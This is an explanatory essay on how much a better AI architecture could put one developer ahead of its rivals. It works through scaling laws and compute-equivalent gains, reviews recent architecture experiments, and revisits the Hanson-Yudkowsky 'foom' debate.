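# How far a better AI architecture could put one developer ahead, and how to measure it

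## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The architecture of an AI model is its design, meaning which computations the model performs and how each one feeds into the next. It is separate from the model's training data, size and training procedure. Developers change architectures often, mostly in small ways and occasionally in large ones. A better architecture lets a developer reach the same ability with less computing, or more ability with the same computing. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one such improvement could put a single developer far ahead of all others. Part of that question can now be tested by experiment.

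Suppose two companies have equal numbers of the same chip, the same training text, equally good staff, and equally capable current models. Then a researcher at one company finds a better design. How much more capable does the design make that company's next model, and how many months pass before the other company has a model as good?

Real rivals differ in many ways at once, so nobody will ever observe this case in its pure form. But it shows that an answer must give both the size of the lead and how long it lasts. Researchers usually express the size as a multiple of computing power, called the compute-equivalent gain.

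### Training, compute, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training starts with random parameters. A program runs text through the model, compares the predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made those tokens more probable. The first stage of training, pretraining, repeats this over trillions of tokens. The next stage, post-training, consists largely of reinforcement learning, in which the program rewards successful answers. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that post-training teaches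 models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token. By that rule, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 6 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. This number doesn't depend on how fast the chips run, so it can be used to compare companies with different machines.

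Loss is the model's average prediction error on text outside its training data, and lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published some of the company's figures, all measured on its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the latest models below 0.8. Small drops in loss can accompany large gains in ability. Pachocki associates GPT-3.5's level with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with productive step-by-step reasoning, and that of the latest models with major results in mathematics and cybersecurity. Loss cannot fall to zero because no text is perfectly predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go. Two companies' losses are not directly comparable if they were measured on different text.

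If a developer trains the same design at several compute budgets and plots the losses, the points fall close to a smooth curve. The curve fitted to those points is called a scaling law. The developer can use it to predict the loss at an untested budget, but the prediction becomes less reliable the further that budget is from the tested ones.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a made-up example that uses ability in place of loss. A model costing $1 million solves 20% of important coding tasks, one costing $10 million solves 40%, and one costing $100 million solves 60%. A design that halves the compute needed would then cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million. If the two companies each have $10 million to spend, the one with this design gets the model that would have cost its rival $20 million. Since each tenfold increase in spending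 adds 20 points, a doubling adds about six, so its model scores about 46% instead of 40%. With a tenfold better design, it would score 60%. A compute multiplier that sounds large can thus bring a modest gain in ability, and anyone who calls a design "twice as good" has to say whether they mean compute or ability.

The example also assumes that the new design helps equally at every compute budget. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out in its newsletter *Gradient Updates* that a new design can change the slope of the curve as well as its position. In that case, the advantage depends on how much compute the company has.

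### Four designs

Most of the evidence on what architecture is worth comes from comparisons among four kinds of model.

The LSTM (long short-term memory) was the standard design for language before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step, small learned gates control how much of the old memory stays and how much new information enters, and the LSTM can't recover what drops out. Step 1,000 also depends on the result of step 999, so much of the capacity of a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once sits idle.

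The transformer, introduced in 2017, has no running memory of this kind. Its central operation is attention, in which the model computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes in information from the relevant ones. During training, a chip can process all positions of a text together. However, the work of attention grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length quadruples the work. Transformers also have trouble with state tracking, which means following something through a series of changes when the answer depends on their order.

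An ordinary transformer uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture of experts instead has layers that contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that scores the experts for each token. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* describes the usual scheme, in which each token goes to its few highest-scoring experts. The model can therefore have a great many parameters but use only as much compute per token as a much smaller model. One difficulty is that the router can send too many tokens to a few experts and leave the others idle.

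A hybrid mixes attention layers with recurrent layers, which descend from the LSTM but have a simpler update that chips can compute in parallel. Attention gives direct access to every earlier token, but its computation rises steeply with length, while a recurrent layer compresses the past into a fixed-size state and its computation rises only in proportion to length (*Balancing Memory Pathways*, 2026). Combining the two is not entirely new, since attention began as an addition to recurrent networks and only later replaced them (*Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models*, 2026). Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, call hybrids a mainstream choice. Alibaba's Qwen3.5, for instance, has three recurrent layers for each layer of full attention. A model can be both a hybrid and a mixture of experts, since the two ideas concern different parts of it.

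One recent experiment comes close to the case of the two companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute that publishes its training code and logs, had built Olmo 3, a transformer with 7 billion parameters. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of its attention layers with recurrent ones and trained the resulting model on up to 6 trillion tokens. The hybrid matched the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49% fewer. The transformer therefore needs about 1.5 times the compute to match the hybrid on loss and about twice the compute to match it on MMLU, so even for a single pair of models, the size of the gain depends on the measure. The hybrid was also 2.5 points worse at code straight after pretraining, and overtook the transformer there only after a further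 stage of training.

### What counts as architecture

The institute could attribute most of that difference to the design because it kept nearly everything else the same. Two off-the-shelf models usually differ in at least five ways besides their design.

Better data can matter more than all changes to the model combined. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public model recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models on the combinations. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Attributing the whole improvement between a 2019 model and a 2025 model to design would therefore include the gain from data. The models were tiny by current standards, though, and Patel and Han expect that filtering the data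 may matter less in large ones.

The simplest mistake is to confuse a larger model with a better architecture. A transformer with ten times the parameters and enough data is a better model, but it has the same architecture and costs much more. For example, the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the lower loss of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to its size in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

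The optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the parameters. A developer can replace it without changing the design. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes how some developers have begun to replace AdamW, long the standard optimizer, with the newer Muon. Hardware efficiency is how well the chips carry out a given calculation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that FlashAttention, a program that reorganizes how a chip handles attention, saves time and energy without changing the number of operations.

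Post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss. In Kaplan's figures, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904. On an index that combines many capability tests, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's loss chart that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning. Someone who saw only the finished products could easily have attributed that progress to architectural breakthroughs.

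Data and size are fairly easy to hold constant. Separating architecture from the rest of the training recipe (the optimizer, the schedule and the many numerical settings) is much harder, because a design works only with settings that suit it. Using identical settings for both designs therefore favors whichever design the settings came from. Even the Olmo comparison needed adjustments, because recurrent layers take more parameters than the attention layers they replaced. Merrill and colleagues reduced the number and width of the units inside each layer, ended with 7.0 billion parameters against 6.8 billion, and changed a few other settings too. Wang and colleagues let researchers reuse an old design's learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) when the new design resembles the old one. When it doesn't, they offer a procedure with a fresh search, which takes more compute.

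Gundlach and colleagues ran into the same trouble with optimizers. They found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with plain gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, when each update used a batch of more than 128 examples. Researchers had long thought this optimizer was inherently worse for transformers, until later work found settings that almost closed the gap. Gundlach and colleagues concede that the LSTM might also have good settings that nobody has found. An experiment therefore measures the gap between two designs when each is trained as well as people currently know how, and people have put far more effort into training transformers.

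Hardware efficiency is also hard to separate from design. Much of the transformer's practical advantage over the LSTM is that chips can train it in parallel, which a count of operations doesn't capture. Patel and Han argue that many model changes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

Published numbers seldom separate architecture from the rest of the training method. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for architecture, optimizer and schedule together, and Patel and Han's "model recipe" is similarly broad. The distinction hardly matters to the company in the example, since a secret optimizer is as useful as a secret architecture, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to quote such a number as the value of an architecture.

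### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement that a breakthrough in architecture could put one developer far ahead contains three claims: that a better design exists, that one developer gets it before the others, and that the advantage lasts.

A single laboratory can determine whether a design is better by training old and new versions under matched conditions. The Olmo experiment provides this kind of evidence, but it doesn't show who else has the design.

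Showing who was first with an idea takes historical evidence of who used it, when, and how many others were close to it. The Allen Institute was not first with hybrids, since Nvidia, Alibaba and the Chinese company Moonshot had already trained large ones. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind, many equivalent to about 1.2 times the compute, some to about 2 times and a rare few to about 10 times. If that is right, the example of the two companies needs correcting, because the company without the new design has probably found something else in the meantime, and only the difference between their discoveries gives either one a lead. Outsiders can seldom check this because, as Wang and colleagues complain, the companies' public reports rarely record which ideas succeeded and which failed. Companies sometimes leave this information out deliberately.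 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had withheld what drives its recent speed-up, partly to avoid giving others a roadmap.

How long an advantage in architecture lasts depends on how fast ideas spread and how fast rivals can train a new model around them. Measuring it requires following a particular design from the first developer that used it to the date when rivals had it working too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates 13 to 14 months if they could not learn from the Americans' work. These figures combine the effects of architecture with those of everything else, including chips, data and money. A rival can keep up despite a worse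 design by spending more, or fall behind with the same design because it lacks chips.

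## The dispute that raised the question: Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture

In November 2008 Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias, a blog he then shared with Yudkowsky, what would persuade them to invest in an imaginary company called UberTool. The company would improve its tools in private, use the better tools to make still better ones, and emerge only when it could undercut most industries at once. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was forecasting much the same thing for AI, with one small project's system improving itself until it outdid the rest of the world. Both men called this event "foom". They argued about it on the blog, and then live at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the live debate.

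Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help improve one another. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without having displaced anyone. Hanson thought this happened because a tool needs thousands of small insights besides the few key ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had never done enough to improve the minds of the people designing them.

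Hanson listed conditions under which the best competitor in a field pulls far ahead of the others, including "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, and little leakage of information between competitors. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added to it. Both also thought that an economy with capable AI could grow much faster than today's. But they disagreed about whether AI design is lumpy and whether one team's discoveries stay with that team.

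The Jane Street audience voted before and after the ninety-minute debate on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. Support fell from 45 to 32 and opposition from 40 to 33, so the debate mainly made people less sure.

### What they meant by architecture and content

On stage, Hanson traced the dispute to "an inclination toward architecture or content". He used "architecture" to mean a structure that lets a system learn and grow once it has senses and some access to the world, and "content" to mean what the system knows, including its routines and strategies. Yudkowsky had written in 2008 that intelligence is mostly about architecture, and that architecture is mostly about deep insights.

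The boundary between architecture and content is hard to draw. Issawiki's *Architecture*, a page of notes on the term, records another of Hanson's definitions, in which content is a system's small modular features and architecture is its most important and least modular ones. This makes architecture important by definition. Hanson also told the Jane Street audience that if an architecture consists of a million little pieces, it is really content, so a thousand small design improvements would count as evidence for his side. Measuring the size of each improvement would test the two views better than arguing over what to call it.

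Issawiki also distinguishes two levels that the debaters often conflated: the learning program that people write, which may be short, and the learned system it produces, which may be enormously complicated. In a language model, the network design and the rest of the training recipe belong to the first level, and the knowledge stored in billions of parameters belongs to the second. Yudkowsky's "architecture" covers most of the first level, including how a system learns, so it is broader than network design.

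### Yudkowsky's case: a few deep insights

Yudkowsky's argument needs four premises:

1. A mind's power comes mainly from how well it learns, and a good learner acquires content quickly.
2. Learning well depends on a small number of deep insights, and only a few of them are still missing.
3. One team can find the missing insights before its rivals and keep them.
4. The resulting system can improve its own design, and those improvements stay inside the project.

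If all four hold, one project leaves the others behind. Yudkowsky thought this could happen within weeks, but said his argument would work just as well if it took two years.

After considering what an encyclopedia of cognitive science covers, Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights were still missing, each the size of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, and certainly not one or a thousand. (An early *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* omits a "can't" just before this passage, which makes him seem to expect a thousand.) Later that evening he said that one or two might be enough to put a system far ahead. Nobody could check either number at the time, and he admitted that this part of his case was intuitive.

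He also argued that the brain's starting design must be small, because most of the genome's 750 megabytes is probably junk and some 30,000 genes have to specify the whole body. This is a good reason to think nobody has to write an adult's knowledge into a machine by hand, but the design's size is a poor measure of how many insights it contains, because a small file can hold many ideas. A reader commenting on the *Partial Transcript* remarked that one megabyte containing a thousand deep insights would be far harder to understand than a petabyte containing ten insights and a long list of parts.

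Yudkowsky emphasized that transistors switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, set this aside because every competing team has silicon chips and editable code. He was right, because a developer can gain a lead over its rivals only from something they lack, even if its machine is far ahead of human brains.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence that architecture matters most was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, too recently, he thought, for evolution to have built complex new machinery. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. Chimpanzees have skills that humans lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but there is no science in which they outperform humans by knowing more of the relevant facts. He concluded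 that a small change in architecture had made a huge difference in ability.

Hanson answered that the change had let humans accumulate culture. Language allowed people to pass on their discoveries, and culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and then it grows quickly. On this account, most of the growth came from content, and the change that made it possible happened once. Yudkowsky's scenario requires that AI developers still have more such changes to find, and Hanson saw little reason to expect them. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who learned a remarkable amount by watching people teach his mother but never became a scientist. Hanson replied that people with low IQs don't reach the top of science either, and that nobody has reason to think they lack some piece of brain architecture.

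If human brains have nearly the same areas as chimpanzee brains but are about four times as large, the most obvious difference is size rather than design, and the comparison may not be about architecture at all. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that the important differences are almost certainly algorithmic, but the scans he described don't establish that.

The chimpanzee comparison is also weak evidence about leads between developers. As Hanson noted in 2008, chimpanzees could not acquire the useful human genes, whereas AI companies can read one another's papers and hire one another's staff. Yudkowsky thought AI projects resembled species in this respect. Each wrote most of its own code, and the designs he saw at conferences were so different that he expected an improvement to one AI to be of little use to another. This was a fair description of the field in 2008, but his argument depended on designs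 staying different. Hanson expected them to converge, as the designs of cars and computers had.

### Hanson's case: many small pieces

Hanson's argument also breaks down into premises:

1. A mind is powerful because it contains a great many useful pieces of knowledge and skill.
2. New architectures mostly rearrange old ones, so large gains from architecture are rare.
3. The useful pieces come from many places, and they leak or change hands before any one team can gather most of them.

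It follows that developers improve together, possibly very fast, and that none of them gets far ahead. Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could lay out a city in the desert with better-placed roads and pipes, but hardly anyone would move there, because a city's value comes from its people and the many specific things they do. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job. The comparisons show what each man expected to find, but they aren't evidence for it.

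Hanson based the claim about rearrangement on older AI researchers telling one another that proposals for new architectures keep returning to similar ideas. He added that most successes came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing. Even if the older researchers were right, a new arrangement of familiar parts can be worth a lot, and the origin of the parts doesn't show how much computing the design saves. The transformer was itself a rearrangement, since attention was already in use in recurrent networks.

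Hanson did allow for large insights, since he supposed that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones. This leaves open whether most progress comes from the large ones or the small ones. By Amodei's figures, a small improvement is worth 1.2 times the compute and a large one 10 times. If gains multiply, it takes about 13 small improvements to equal one large one (1.2^13 ≈ 10.7). A company that makes five small discoveries for every large one therefore gets most of its progress from the large ones, as Yudkowsky expected, while a company that makes fifty gets most of it from the small ones, as Hanson expected.

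### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson's favorite example of the importance of content came from the AI researcher Douglas Lenat. Lenat's program Eurisko, which both debaters admired, looked for useful ideas by applying rules of thumb that it could also modify. It helped win war game tournaments by finding unconventional tactics, although Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit. Then its improvement slowed and stopped. Lenat concluded that it had stalled because it had too little knowledge, and that a system with enough knowledge would learn faster as its knowledge grew.

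Lenat acted on this conclusion in 1984 by starting Cyc, a project whose staff wrote common-sense facts by hand in a logical language. The collection eventually reached about 25 million statements. In 1993, Lenat and his colleague Guha called content the bottleneck for AI and described the software as scaffolding for collecting it. Hanson thought this was reasonable and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge.

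Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed testing a program by replacing the English names inside it with meaningless symbols and seeing what it could still do. A chess program would play exactly as well as before, but he thought Cyc would be left with some simple logic and mathematics and nothing about the real world. At Jane Street he counted Cyc's failure to take off as slight evidence against Hanson, who answered that it might not have enough content yet. A few days later Hanson added that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. With so many possible explanations for Cyc's failure, it is hard to say what result would have counted against Hanson.

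Yudkowsky was right about Cyc, which language models overtook without using its database. Lenat's reasoning had a gap from the beginning. A program can stall because it lacks knowledge, a good design or enough computing power, and Eurisko's history doesn't show which of these it lacked. In the discussion thread *[SEQ RERUN] I Heart CYC*, one reader argued that it lacked computing power, on the grounds that people learn nearly everything they know from a starting design smaller than some existing software.

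Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing content by hand, but much weaker evidence against the view that content matters. A language model learns mostly from human writing, and in Patel and Han's small models better data saved more compute than better recipes did. Yudkowsky could reply that a fairly simple, general program does the learning, and that he had said a good architecture would make this possible. Both points are fair, because the first is about the data and the second is about the program that learns from it.

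### Growth, copying and secrets

Hanson expected developers to stay close together, based on economic history. He counted three times when world economic growth sped up enormously: the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry. Humans displaced their nearest competitors entirely. Farming spread about half through farmers taking new territory and half through neighbors copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early in the Industrial Revolution, but it needed the rest of northern Europe and never dominated it. Hanson attributed this shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected the trend to continue.

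Three events are very few for a trend, and Hanson himself called them a useful but weak guide. Yudkowsky complained that everyone has a favorite set of past events and no way to show that AI belongs in it. Hanson had better data from research on innovation, which found that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Locomotives, for example, became faster and more efficient in small steps. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve this way too, but only after an early period with very large insights to find. The history of locomotive improvements is poor evidence about that early period because it starts after the locomotive was invented.

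The exchange about secrecy bears most directly on how long a lead would last. Yudkowsky said that organizations willing to pay for secrecy can have it, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example. Hanson said that software companies settle in Silicon Valley, knowing that departing employees will take ideas with them, because they also gain from their neighbors' leaks. A team may have thirty insights its rivals lack, he said, but the rivals have thirty of their own, so the overall advantage is small. Yudkowsky also cited a study, which he thought was by McKinsey, that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories and found that the less efficient ones took ten years to go out of business. If that is right, a better method can exist for years without everyone using it.

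An audience member observed that one key idea is easier to leak than a huge body of linked knowledge. This is a problem for both men, and neither dealt with it properly. If a few insights are enough, as Yudkowsky argued, a departing employee could explain them in an afternoon, and the developer who found them might not keep the lead he expected. Hanson expected advances to spread among developers, but the vast store of content he thought a mind needs may be quite hard to copy.

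Hanson conceded one case in which a single team might jump ahead. A computer model of a scanned human brain would be useless until it was correct, and then it would work as well as a person. The first team to build a correct model could have an enormous advantage if computing were cheap. He saw no such threshold in ordinary AI design, where he expected partial progress to be useful.

### AlphaGo Zero

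Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument over AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that Google DeepMind announced in October 2017. The previous AlphaGo had used one neural network to propose moves and another to judge positions, and it had learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both jobs and learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. After three days it was better than any human.

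In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. He argued that a single laboratory, DeepMind, had discarded all the Go knowledge that players had built up over centuries and produced a stronger program, using a simpler design and no market of specialized components. He added that computer Go had gone from posing no threat to professionals to playing far better than any human in about two years, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed game, which suits self-play, and that AlphaGo is not a general AI.

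Hanson replied that his claim had always concerned abilities as broad as the world economy. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting programs for ordering lists and linear regression for making predictions, and he considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool. He argued that broad systems combine many tools in complicated ways, and that most of the work lies in managing the complications. He said the complexity of the strongest broad systems would be better evidence than the simplicity of one narrow system.

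His point about breadth is sound, but the evidence still counts for something. Human knowledge of Go was content in exactly his sense, and it turned out to be unnecessary. That result has not carried over to every later system. DeepMind's program for StarCraft, a game with hidden information and far more possible actions, began by imitating human players, and language models imitate vast amounts of human writing.

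DeepMind's paper in *Nature*, by David Silver and colleagues, includes an experiment that bears on architecture more directly than either man's reading. The researchers compared four designs. Each used either one network to both propose moves and judge positions, or a separate network for each task. The layers were either plain convolutional ones, which look for local patterns on the board, or residual ones, which add shortcuts that carry information past a layer and make deeper networks easier to train. All four learned from the same set of games and used the same search program, with five seconds for each move.

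Residual layers raised playing strength by more than 600 Elo points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. A player rated 600 points above its opponent should score about 97%, and one rated 1,200 points above should score about 99.9%. With the same training games, the two design changes together produced a player that would almost never lose to one without them.

The comparison does not fully isolate design, because the residual networks had 20 blocks of layers and the convolutional ones 12, so depth changed along with the type of layer. The combined network also needed less computing per position, which helps when time is limited, although Silver and colleagues thought the greater benefit came from making one network learn features useful for both jobs. Elo points also measure the odds of winning a game, not how much computing a design saves.

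The experiment supports Yudkowsky's view that single changes can make large differences. It also supports Hanson's view that ideas spread between developers, since half of the gain came from residual networks, which any competitor could read about. Researchers at Microsoft had published them in 2015 for recognizing images.

### Who predicted better

About fifteen years after the exchange began, a reader scored the book's predictions that events had since tested. Yudkowsky won on Cyc, and narrowly on his expectation that AI would arrive before brain emulation. Hanson won on whether AI systems would come to share designs, whether improvements would pass easily between them, and how much computing power would matter. Yudkowsky had estimated that a human-level mind could probably run on a 2008 desktop, or perhaps even one from 1996, but progress in the 2010s came with enormous increases in compute.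 The reader put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

Other readers disputed several of these judgments. One thought Yudkowsky should win on sharing, because developers mostly retrain their systems from scratch and reuse surprisingly little. Another noted that engineers can merge two networks by averaging their parameters only if the networks began training from a common starting point, which rules out most pairs of large models. On computing power, a reader compared sending modern chips back to 2008 with sending back the transformer paper, and guessed that researchers would have made a lot of progress with the paper even on the hardware of the time. Researchers can run a version of this experiment today by training old and new designs on the same hardware.

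The reviewer left the number of insights undecided. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small things, which seems to fit Hanson's view. A critic replied that the difference was mostly compute, plus the engineering needed to use it, and predicted that a simple program would soon match GPT-4. Such wide disagreement among readers about the results suggests that the original predictions were too vague to score well, so I would put little weight on a final tally of five.

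Yudkowsky thought events had gone further in his direction than he had argued. He wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it began to generalize, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute. The reviewer searched the book for a clear prediction that simple designs would generalize widely and found only related claims. Yudkowsky's remark also counts partly against his earlier view, because if a simple design becomes powerful through more computing, then much of the progress he had expected from insight comes from computing instead, and a rival with enough chips has little to copy.

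Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* makes the stronger claim that scale improves performance more reliably than clever architecture does. One of its examples is computer vision, where convolutional networks trained on large datasets replaced features that programmers had designed by hand. But a convolutional network is itself an architecture, so this example combines a new design with greater scale and can't show what either would have achieved alone.

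### What an experiment could check

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said that he could change his view of intelligence if he saw big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance. Important architectural differences between human and other primate brains would also influence him. AI developers can look for such innovations directly, and Hanson and Yudkowsky would expect them to find different things.

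| What to measure | If Yudkowsky is right | If Hanson is right | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of single gains | A few changes save many times the compute | Nearly all changes save a little | Train the old and new designs on the same data and compare the compute each needs |
| Distribution of gains | A handful account for most of the progress | Small gains together outweigh the large ones | Remove improvements singly and in groups, and rank what each contributed |
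| Carry-over between systems | A change made for one design does little for a different one | Designs converge, and most changes transfer | Add the same change to several separately developed models |
| Speed of spread | The finder keeps the advantage long enough to pull away | Rivals copy it or find equivalents first | Date the first use and each rival's first working version |

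## Choosing a measure of architectural advantage

To compare how much compute different designs save, researchers need a measure that means the same thing for every design. The usual choice is the compute-equivalent gain, written f(C), which is the number of operations used to train an old design, C, divided by the number the new design needs to perform equally well. If the old design needs 10²⁰ operations to reach some loss and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹, the gain at C = 10²⁰ is 5.

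Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain as a function of C because it can differ from one budget to the next. A single figure such as 5 is the gain at only one budget. Epoch AI multiplies the gain by the compute a developer uses and calls the result "effective compute", which is roughly the budget a rival would need to do as well with the old design. This measure is useful for the case of the two companies mainly because companies can buy compute, so the gain shows how many more chips a rival would need to make up for a worse design.

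### Deriving the gain from two scaling laws

Nobody can afford to train both designs at every budget, so researchers usually calculate the gain from scaling laws fitted to a few budgets. Suppose the two laws are:

old design: loss = E + a·C^(−α)

new design: loss = E + b·C^(−β)

E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. The numbers a and b set its size, and the scaling exponents α and β set how fast it falls. With an exponent of 0.08, for example, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about 17%.

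Let C′ be the compute at which the new design matches the old one. The two losses are then equal, and E cancels because both laws contain it:

a·C^(−α) = b·C′^(−β)

Solving for C′ gives C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) · C^(α/β). The gain is C divided by C′:

**f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)**

If the exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the formula reduces to (a/b)^(1/α), which is the same at every budget, so the gain is scale-invariant. If the new design has the larger exponent, its loss falls faster and the gain grows with compute. If it has the smaller exponent, the gain shrinks and can drop below 1, in which case a design that did better in small tests does worse in large ones. Both are scale-dependent gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that a researcher who somehow knew a gain was scale-invariant could measure it with one test at any size,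 while measuring a scale-dependent gain takes tests at many sizes.

As an example with invented numbers, let α be 0.08 and β be 0.10, and suppose the gain is 10 at 10¹⁸ operations. The exponent of C is 1 − 0.08/0.10 = 0.2, so the gain grows as C^0.2. Going from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ operations multiplies compute by 10⁵ and the gain by (10⁵)^0.2 = 10. The gain at 10²³ operations is therefore 100, even though nobody has improved the design.

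C is the old design's budget, so a gain of 100 at 10²³ means that the new design needs only 10²¹ operations to match an old one trained with 10²³. A company that uses 10²³ operations on the new design gets a better model than that, and a rival with the old design would need about 3 × 10²⁵ operations to match it, or roughly 300 times as much. These two multipliers are equal only when the gain is scale-invariant, so anyone quoting a scale-dependent gain has to say whose budget it refers to.

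The extrapolated gain in this example is also sensitive to small errors in β. With everything else unchanged, the gain at 10²³ would be about 60 if β were really 0.095 and about 155 if it were 0.105. The gain measured at 10¹⁸ can therefore be quite accurate while the extrapolated gain is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

Gundlach and colleagues found a = 39.7 and α = 0.067 for the LSTM, and b = 86.2 and β = 0.093 for a modern transformer. The transformer's coefficient is more than twice as large, which on its own would make its loss higher, but its loss falls faster with compute. With these values, the formula gives a gain of about 7 at 10¹⁶ operations and about 26 at 10¹⁸. The gain is 1 at about 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better design, though that is outside the range used for the fit.

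The same fits show how hard it is to establish that a gain is scale-invariant. An older style of transformer had an exponent of 0.089, so close to the modern one's 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues treat the difference as scale-invariant. But if the gap of 0.004 were real and held at every scale, the modern design's gain would roughly double between 10¹⁶ and 10²³ operations. That change is small compared with the LSTM's, but about as large as many of the improvements researchers want to measure.

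### The irreducible loss

The derivation assumes that both designs have the same irreducible loss. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this loss comes from the unpredictability of the text, so it should depend on the data and not on the model. They fitted it separately for their main designs, got values close to 1.9, and used 1.9 for all of them. Wang and colleagues instead let each architecture have its own value.

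Fitting a separate irreducible loss for each design can greatly change the gain. Suppose a fit puts the old design's irreducible loss at 1.90 and the new one's at 1.85 (again invented numbers). Once the new design gets below 1.90, the old one can't match it on any budget, and the gain is undefined or, loosely, infinite. But a difference of 0.05 may only be an error in the fit. Estimates of the irreducible loss for broadly similar web text range from 1.68 to 2.01, and the largest run Wang and colleagues used to test their laws, at nearly 10²¹ operations, still had a loss of about 2.5. An infinite gain is weak evidence of a real limit if it rests only on two fitted values far below any measured loss.

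*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same ratio, which it calls "efficiency leverage", to compare mixtures of experts with ordinary (dense) transformers. Its definition explicitly requires that some compute budget let the dense model reach the same loss. The paper also fits loss as a power of compute with no irreducible term, so under that fit such a budget always exists.

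### The gain depends on the baseline

The measured gain from a new architecture depends on which older architecture it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues show how large this effect can be with a hypothetical series of mixture-of-experts transformers that share one design but are each trained with more compute than the last. Their compute-equivalent gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays constant at 2 when measured against a dense transformer.

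Both figures describe the same models. The LSTM's loss falls more slowly with compute, so it drops further behind each time the budget goes up. In this example, researchers found nothing new after the first year and just bought more chips, but someone who had only the first figure might think they kept finding better designs.

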